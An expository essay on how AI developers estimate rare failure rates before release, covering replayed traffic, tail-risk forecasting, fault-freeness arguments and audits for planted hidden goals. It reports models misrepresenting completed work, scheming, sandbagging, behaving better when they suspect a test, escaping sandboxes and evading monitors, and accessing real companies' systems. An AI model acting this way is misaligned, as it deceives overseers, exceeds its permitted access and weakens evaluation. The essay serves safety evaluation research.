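Before a model is released, it is hard to test it on a random sample of the prompts it will receive, because people have not sent them yet. The difficulty does not come from the number of possible prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens each, but if the test prompts are sampled at random from real use, the bound on the failure rate from a failure-free test depends only on the number of tests. Pollsters, similarly, don't need a bigger sample for a bigger country.

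A company with a popular product can reproduce the conditions of use fairly closely by testing a new model on requests that people sent to the previous one. Those requests will differ somewhat from future ones. Students ask for different things in term time and in the holidays, a more capable model attracts harder tasks, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. Each new model also needs its own record of test results.

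Long runs cause a separate problem. An agent that repairs software may take hundreds of actions in a run, and each one depends on what came before. Suppose testers record 1,000 runs of 200 actions. They have 200,000 actions but fewer than 200,000 independent tests. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several members of each household, and they estimate the effective sample size with the formula

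n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of actions, m is the number in each run, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two actions in the same run. If ρ is 0, all 200,000 actions count as independent tests. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 9,600 independent tests, and if ρ is 1, they count as 1,000, one for each run. When ρ is 1, a record with no failures supports a bound of three failures in 1,000 actions, not three in 200,000. The formula was designed for estimating averages and is only a rough guide for very rare failures, so counting whole runs is safer.

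Separate runs can be dependent too. If testers write 100 scenarios and run each one 50 times, they learn much more about those scenarios than about the ones they did not write.

Counting whole runs makes testing take more work. If each run lasts a day, testers could collect the 4,600 clean runs needed for a bound of one in 1,000 by running 4,600 copies at once. But they would also have to build realistic surroundings for each copy and check 4,600 days of work.

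OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it, and concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it matches both the distribution and the length of runs in real deployment. Its staff turned the failures they had observed into new tests and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is good evidence that the tests measured something relevant to real use. But tests built from known failures over-represent known triggers, so the failure rate on them is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

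### Replaying production traffic

OpenAI researchers have also tried to sample the profile directly. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, which three of them wrote in December 2025, describes evaluations based on production data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a later paper by the same three and other colleagues (Williams, Sheahan et al.), tests how well such evaluations predict failure rates.

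The method starts with conversations between users and an earlier model. The researchers pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model follows fixed instructions to check the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies flagged for each kind is its forecast rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic and compare the two rates.

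Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results used to check them. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
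|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. It also had the direction of change wrong.

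Over three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This overstates their accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and forecasts that are all wrong by a factor of three could still correlate well. A harder test is to compare them with the assumption that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did best in categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in eight of 11.

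The simulation also did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before. Of 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 and the usual tests predicted seven. Replaying traffic therefore seems to be a good way to notice whether a new model is better or worse at something, but only a rough way to estimate how often it will misbehave.

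To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4, so that any difference from the observed rates had to come from the replay software and not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the software. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve the software more easily than they can predict users. But the result concerns successive releases of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn that it isn't evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden expansion in what models can do.

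Rates also varied while a single model was deployed, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to OpenAI's standing instructions may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

For misgeneralized goals, the main weakness is that the new model writes only one reply in a conversation an older model has conducted, so it never has to deal with a situation its own earlier choices created. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but an agent with an unwanted goal could steer a long task somewhere the older model would never have taken it.

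Replaying agent runs is harder, because the agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated ending to the same run and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the additional material and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

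Outsiders cannot usually get private traffic, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With it, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Old public data is evidently of some use for ordinary chat, but conversations from 2023 are unlikely to contain the tasks that people now give to agents.

The team also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies and found none. If, as the team assumes, there are at most ten new kinds and the search never overlooks one that appears ten times or more, it would have found any new kind that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. The search would miss much rarer failures. Similarly, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

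All these rates also depend on recognizing failures. To detect deception, the judges often rely on the model's written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a record with no detected failures will be weaker evidence of reliability, even if the sample of conversations is perfectly representative.

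### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by counting failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton took small language models that always choose the most probable token and estimated how often a model would produce a particular rare token on artificial distributions of prompts. One method fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary prompts and extrapolated from it. Another, importance sampling, searched for prompts that produce the token and then corrected for oversampling them. Importance sampling worked better, and both methods beat simple counting.

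The correction uses the same ratio Q(x)/P(x) that adjusts a bound for a changed profile. If testers suspected the rare context in which the model fails 40 per cent of the time, they could estimate its contribution to the overall failure rate from 100 tests, instead of drawing 750,000 random inputs in the hope of seeing one failure. But they would also have to know how common the context was. Importance sampling also misses any trigger that the search never comes near.

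In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of ordinary queries to predict failures across a much larger number. Their method uses the probability that the model fails on each query, rather than just whether it failed. A normal test would probably show no difference between a query on which the model fails once in 10,000 attempts and one on which it fails once in a million. But if a small sample contains a few queries of the first kind, a sample a hundred times larger probably contains some on which the model fails much more often.

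The testers take a set of queries, say 1,000, from the same distribution as the future ones. They measure f for each query, either by sampling many replies or by calculating from the model's token probabilities how likely it is to write a particular harmful sentence. They then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln f)

The score rises with f. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, the far ends of many distributions have one of a few simple shapes. Jones and colleagues argue that one of these, the Gumbel shape, fits here. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is nearly a straight line when ψ is large. They fit that line to the ten highest scores:

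ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that only one query in n would exceed,

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a,

and convert it back to a probability with f = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the line implies that one query in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and under this extrapolation it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then fail about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. If somebody sent that query a few dozen times, a model that looked safe in the original test would have a reasonable chance of giving a harmful reply.

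Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), although 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

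They also forecast how common especially bad queries would be, such as those with a failure probability above 0.5, when these were too rare to be expected in the test set. The average error was a factor of six or seven. With the bell curve, it was a factor in the thousands, which shows how badly a model of typical behaviour can describe the extremes. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one target reply among as many as 500,000, the average error was a factor of about 20.

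Another experiment, by Jones and colleagues, is closer to goal misgeneralization. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in cases where no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when forecasting matters most. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not show what a model would do in a real task.

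These errors are small enough for the forecasts to serve as a warning, but too large for certifying a demanding reliability target. The method also works only if risk rises gradually across the sample, so that the worst queries are more extreme versions of the bad ones. If a model instead has a sharp trigger, such as misbehaving whenever a prompt mentions a certain date and behaving normally otherwise, the ten highest scores in a sample without that date give no evidence of the trigger. Replayed traffic would expose it if the date came up often enough. Neither method accounts for conditions absent from the sampled distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that distribution changes.

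More recently, researchers have tried to combine the approaches. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could deliberately include more of the conversations likely to cause misbehaviour and then correct for the bias. The research they cite for this includes *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), in which Angell, Singhal and colleagues address rare outputs. But a skewed sample of old conversations would still contain only the situations in those conversations, so it could not reveal a failure that depends on an ability or a tool that previous models lacked.

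### Being tested as an input

A test can match the conditions of use in every respect its designers considered and still differ in a way the model can detect. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score was the probability of rating a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. Both did better on agent runs than on chats.

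Williams and colleagues measured the same ability in GPT-5.2, along with two kinds of awareness that it showed in its reasoning without being asked.

| Source of the run | Classified as a test when asked | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Reasoned about the oversight process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
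| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model often relied on obvious clues to tell tests from real use, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed traffic avoids most of these clues because real users wrote the messages. This may be the method's greatest advantage for studying learned goals, though its estimates of rates are rough.

Newer models seem more likely to consider, during alignment tests, that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true or changing its behaviour. But a test in which the thought occurs in almost every run differs from ordinary use in at least that respect.

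The effect on a measured rate is easy to work out. For a situation s, let r(s) be the chance that the model takes it for a test. Let f₁(s) be the chance of failure if it does and f₀(s) the chance if it doesn't. Then

pfd = Σ Q(s) [r(s) f₁(s) + (1 − r(s)) f₀(s)], summed over all situations s.

Suppose that a model fails in 0.1 per cent of runs when it believes it is being tested and in 5 per cent when it does not. If it believes it is being tested in 96 per cent of test runs, testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent. If it believes this in only 5 per cent of real tasks, its failure rate in use will be about 4.8 per cent, 16 times as high. More tests of the same kind would only make the 0.3 per cent estimate more precise.

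Testers could look separately at the runs where the model showed no suspicion, but there would be only about 40 of these in 1,000. Even if none of the 40 had a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 7 per cent, and the model might have had suspicions that it didn't write down. Counts of written suspicions have become harder to interpret for the same reason. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware, or just less likely to mention it.

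This matters only if f₁ and f₀ differ, and several experiments suggest that they sometimes do. OpenAI and Apollo Research studied this while testing the additional training that cut scheming to under 1 per cent. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, and more when it showed a belief that they were not. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. Schoen and Nitishinskaya later wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being in an evaluation has "already influenced the results" of alignment tests that rely on behaviour.

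Anthropic has tried to directly reduce a model's awareness of being tested. In a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) quoted by Ivanov, its researchers describe suppressing an internal pattern that distinguishes tests from conversations. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to above the normal rate for two earlier Claude models but below that of a third. Suppressing random patterns, or others associated with evaluation awareness, had much less effect. This is better evidence than a correlation, since the researchers changed only the model's internal state. But it does not show that the altered model behaved as it would in real use, because the model may still have been partly aware of the test.

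For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for awareness of being tested that affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic found such awareness in 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated audits, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43 per cent figure to adjust a measured failure rate.

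A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or worse if it thinks that nothing real is at stake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking exercises in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it was connected to the open internet, and it gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. An honest model could have done this in good faith. In AISI's own incident, by contrast, evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 said when questioned but not how often it attacked in replays. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of awareness for each kind of test and cannot assume that every result is too optimistic.

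AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings to make tests harder for models to recognize. This can help for now, but test designers have to keep up with models that are getting better at spotting tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

### What Anthropic's sandbox rate describes

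Developers nevertheless use measured rates to compare models and decide whether to release them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) highlighted its lower tendency to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

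The 3.1 per cent is the average failure rate across scenarios in which Anthropic had made it easier than usual for the model to get out. Estimating a rate per task in use also requires knowing how often real tasks offer similar opportunities. If one task in 10,000 does, the model would misuse the opportunity in about three tasks in a million. If one in ten does, because companies often leave passwords where an agent can find them, the rate would be about three in 1,000.

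The choice of which transcripts to count can change an incident rate by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic's search for cases like the four hacking incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of roughly one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts came from runs with little chance of such an incident. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, limited to hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, found three of the incidents, or one in 47,000. Each rate is correct for the transcripts it covers, but neither gives the risk for a customer's agent.

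*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on AISI's research, describes tests in which models were asked to break out of simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 per cent of its attempts. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. These figures mainly measure whether the model can escape when asked. Anthropic's figure of 3.1 per cent for the same model is meant to measure how often it goes outside the sandbox without being asked.

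Anthropic's result is stronger as a comparison between models. A fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is hard to attribute to chance unless the number of scenarios was very small, and it suggests that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently in situations like these. It is less certain that the difference carries over to real work, because Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

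Mythos 5.2's overall failure rate in the sandbox scenarios was 3.1 per cent, but its rate when it didn't suspect a test could be much higher. Suppose that it suspected a test in 90 per cent of the scenarios and always behaved well when it did. It would then have failed in 31 per cent of the remaining scenarios, not much less than Mythos 5's overall rate. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the rate would be 3.1 per cent whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing separate rates for runs with and without signs of suspicion, and by repeating the scenarios with the model's internal awareness of being tested suppressed.

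## Whether other evidence can show that the fault is absent

When testers cannot reproduce the conditions of use, they can look for evidence that the system doesn't have the fault. An agent that has really learned to go to the coin will go there wherever the coin is, including places the testers never tried. A developer who could show that the agent had learned this would not need to know the operational profile.

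Nobody can be certain that a fault is absent, so engineers use a probability of fault-freeness, the degree of belief that a system contains no fault of a stated class. For a language model, the class has to be narrow because every model makes some mistakes. For example, a developer might claim that a model has no fault that would make it attack uninvolved people's computers. One confirmed attack, like the one by Mythos 5 in July 2026, would refute that claim for that version of the model.

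### A floor under failure-free operation

Developers of airliner software must meet 26 objectives under DO-178C at Level D and 71 at Level A, the most critical level. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that the extra work raises confidence that the software has no faults that could cause serious failures. They then show how to turn that confidence into a prediction.

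Let p_f be the probability that a system is fault-free, and let p be its pfd if it is faulty. A fault-free system handles n demands without failure with certainty. A faulty one does so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ if the demands are independent. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

P(no failure in n demands) = p_f + (1 − p_f)(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that p_f is 0.9 and p is 10⁻⁴. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁵. A second system that certainly has a fault, but has a pfd of only 10⁻⁵, is equally likely to fail on the next demand. Over a long enough period, however, the second system will almost certainly fail, while the first has a 0.9 chance of never failing from such a fault.

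| Demands | No failure, if p_f = 0.9 and p = 10⁻⁴ | No failure, if certainly faulty with pfd 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.0% | 0.005% |

As n grows, the second term of the formula shrinks towards zero and the first stays at 0.9, so the total cannot fall below 0.9. This floor does not depend on the profile. If users sent only inputs from the trigger region, p would rise to 1 and a faulty system would fail at once, but the chance that the system has no fault would still be 0.9. A low failure rate measured in tests does not provide such a floor, because the rate depends on the profile.

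The remaining 10 per cent is an unusual risk because every copy of a model shares its faults. An operator with a million copies faces a one in ten chance that all of them are faulty.

### Adding a clean record

The second term depends on p, which nobody knows. An assessor could express beliefs about p as a probability distribution, but its details would be hard to defend. Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a value for p_f, and then uses the distribution that gives the most pessimistic prediction while still fitting those beliefs.

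In the simplest case, as Rushby and colleagues explain, the worst distribution puts all the doubt on a single value, q. After r demands without failure, the chance of getting through m more is

[p_f + (1 − p_f)(1 − q)^(r+m)] / [p_f + (1 − p_f)(1 − q)^r]

The assessor chooses the q that makes this as small as possible. That worst-case q is an intermediate value, because a system with a large q would probably have failed already, and with a tiny q the next m demands would be unlikely to trigger the fault.

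Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb based on this method. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that a system is fault-free, and who then sees it run for n hours without failure, can expect it to run for another 10n hours without failure. The chance of that, according to the formula, is at least 96 per cent. Without the prior confidence, n hours without failure would support only about an even chance of n more.

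This helps explain how certifiers can approve an airliner after perhaps a thousand test flights, although the A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. Certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. The record from those months then supports a prediction for the next period, when the fleet is larger. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users bear a greater estimated risk, but argue that it is tolerable if the initial confidence is well founded.

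An AI company could release a model to a few users and expand in the same way. However, the formula assumes that future demands will resemble past ones, because it uses the same q for both. If the company gives its agent more autonomy, earlier tasks may have been unable to trigger the fault, and the guarantee falls back to p_f.

The simplest version also requires independent demands and a record with no failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives bounds that don't require independence, and warns that ignoring even slight correlations can lead to badly misplaced confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) deals with records that include failures. If the assessor has stated too few beliefs, the worst-case method treats any failure as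 very strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable. With a more detailed prior, confidence can grow again as failure-free operation continues.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to use the probability of fault-freeness in a system with two channels. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives their argument. Channel A is complex and does the normal work. Channel B is simple and only has to bring the system to a safe state if A fails dangerously.

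Engineers cannot safely multiply the failure rates of two channels, because some inputs may be difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B has a fault. Engineers settle whether B has a fault when they build it, and the answer does not change with the demand that happens to arrive. If p_A is A's pfd and p_B is the probability that B is faulty, then

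P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is faulty) = p_A × p_B

The inequality holds because a fault-free B never fails, and it allows for a faulty B failing every time A does. The bound would therefore hold even if an AI system in channel A found the fault in B, its guard, provided that it could not switch B off.

Several conditions apply. The system must have a safe state and must stay safe as long as either channel works. It also needs a reliable way to detect that A has failed. Channel B has to be simple enough for engineers to argue seriously that it is perfect. Finally, p_A and p_B are unknown, and an assessor can multiply estimates of them only if the doubts about the two channels are independent. A misunderstood requirement could affect both, so Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that a common cause defeats the whole system:

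P(system fails) = C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates. In the chapter's example, C is 10⁻⁵, the lowest figure the British nuclear industry allows anyone to claim, and P_A and P_B are both 10⁻³. The result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from C.

For the unmanned aircraft described earlier, channel A would be the AI and channel B the conventional guidance system that keeps the aircraft in its airspace. If nobody trusts any estimate of the AI's failure rate, engineers can set p_A to 1. Apart from common causes, the chance that the aircraft ever leaves its airspace is then at most the chance that the guidance system is faulty. The result is much less useful when channel B is a second language model, because nobody can yet argue convincingly that such a model is fault-free.

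### What a clean audit is worth

Where no simple guard is possible, confidence has to come from evidence about the model itself. One source of evidence is an alignment audit, in which investigators search the model for hidden or unintended behaviour. The value of an audit depends on how many faults it misses.

Let π be the probability of a fault before the audit, m the share of faulty models that the audit misses and a the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule,

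P(fault, given a clean audit) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

If 100 of 1,000 models have a wrong goal, and an audit catches 80 of them with no false alarms, 920 models will have clean results, including 20 faulty ones. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 2.2 per cent and raises p_f from 0.9 to 0.978. If the audit also flagged half of the sound models, the chance of a fault after a clean result would be 4.3 per cent.

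A second audit of the same quality would reduce the 2.2 per cent to 0.4 per cent if its misses were independent of the first one's, but it would add nothing if it missed the same models. Two audits can miss the same models, just as program versions written by independent teams can fail on the same inputs.

### Searching for planted goals

Researchers need models whose faults they already know to measure a miss rate. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have an objective and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams. Three of the teams found the objective.

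Human teams cannot play the same game twice, so Anthropic replaced them with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent won the game in 13 per cent of attempts, rising to 42 per cent when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. A different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

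In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on documents that described it, and in others by training on conversations that showed it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to reveal the behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

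The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which gave the model many unfinished texts to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models, with the average across all the tools ranging from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group to 22.2 per cent for the hardest. The table shows how much a clean audit would lower the probability of a fault at these rates, starting from 10 per cent and assuming no false alarms.

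| Audit | Faults found | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 2.2% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| AuditBench, hardest group | 22.2% | 8.0% |

The assumption about false alarms is generous. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator always makes ten guesses, so the success rates do not measure how often it would report a fault in a sound model. False alarms can be a serious problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which auditors looked for models that were hiding their abilities. They initially flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities.

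Anthropic's release audit did better on an easier task. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and one researcher, given two hours to reach a verdict, classified all five models correctly. On its own, the agent exposed only one saboteur, because its summaries of thousands of transcripts left out the incriminating examples from the other two.

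Catching three out of three is encouraging but weak evidence of a low miss rate. By the formula for failure-free tests, the true miss rate could be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With two benign models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 per cent.

Redwood Research has tried to make concealed faults easier to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) describes training a student model to imitate an AuditBench model's answers to ordinary requests. The student often picked up the hidden behaviour without fully learning to conceal it. When asked directly, the original models described their hidden behaviour 22 per cent of the time on average, and their students did so 65 per cent of the time at their peak.

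Prasanna and colleagues also checked for false confessions by running the process with a teacher that had no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the student claimed to have it in at most 1.5 per cent of answers. For the other two, the rate reached 16.5 per cent, mainly because the question pressed the model to name a goal. The method worked much worse when the student came from a different base model, or when training had left the teacher barely able to describe its own behaviour.

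### Reading a goal from the network

Interpretability researchers hope to find a model's goal by examining what its network computes, which could work even if the model behaves perfectly throughout the audit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into ordinary language. One copy of the model writes an explanation of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

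Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Earlier interpretability tools had helped auditors find the motivation by leading them to the training data that caused the habits. This approach would not work for a goal with no identifiable source in the data. Auditors without access to the training data found the motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool, and less than 3 per cent of the time without the tool.

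The tool has also produced evidence that ordinary tests could not. In a test of destructive actions during programming, its explanations showed signs 16 per cent of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this down. In real use, the figure was below 1 per cent.

These results are an advance, but a miss rate of 85 per cent or more would barely change p_f. Repeated attempts might help, since ten independent attempts with a 15 per cent chance each would find the motivation about 80 per cent of the time. But the attempts would probably miss some of the same things, and auditors would have to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. Because the explanations can also be false, Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

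The goals that matter most are the hardest to confirm. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which examines a similar type of tool, points out that an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no examples of it to calibrate against. The auditor can rank the tool's answers by confidence and check the top ones by hand, but cannot easily assign them reliable probabilities.

### Planted faults and natural ones

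All these miss rates come from faults that researchers planted, usually through brief extra training on a narrow topic. Such training can leave unusual traces. In one game, an auditor could find a model's secret word by looking for concepts that were active in the network but absent from the conversation. A naturally learned goal may be spread more widely through the weights and leave no such trace.

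Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether success with planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that nobody planted. They collected unexpected behaviours that models had shown on real conversations and other prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The cause was the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

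Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Three tools, including natural language autoencoders, had helped in games with planted behaviours, but here they gave the agent no advantage over reading the transcript alone. Their output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden goal, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that better tools might succeed. Still, the result is a strong reason not to apply a miss rate from planted faults to natural ones without adjustment.

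Even among planted faults, the rates depend on how researchers made the models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues this in its subtitle. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among models with planted biases, those whose outputs stated the bias more often were much easier to audit by prompting, with a correlation of 0.79.

Natural faults could be easier to find than planted ones in some ways. Researchers trained the AuditBench models to keep their secrets, while a model that learns a wrong goal by accident may not try to hide it. But the most worrying natural fault would be a goal that the model deliberately conceals when it recognizes an audit. Prasanna and colleagues write that no existing planted model reliably does this, so no auditing game has yet measured how often auditors would miss such a goal.

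Suppose that half of natural faults are like the planted ones in the example, which the audit catches 80 per cent of the time, and that the audit never catches the other half. The overall miss rate is then 60 per cent, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 10 per cent to about 6.3 per cent. Five-sixths of the remaining risk would come from faults that the audit cannot detect, and further audits of the same kind would not reduce that risk.

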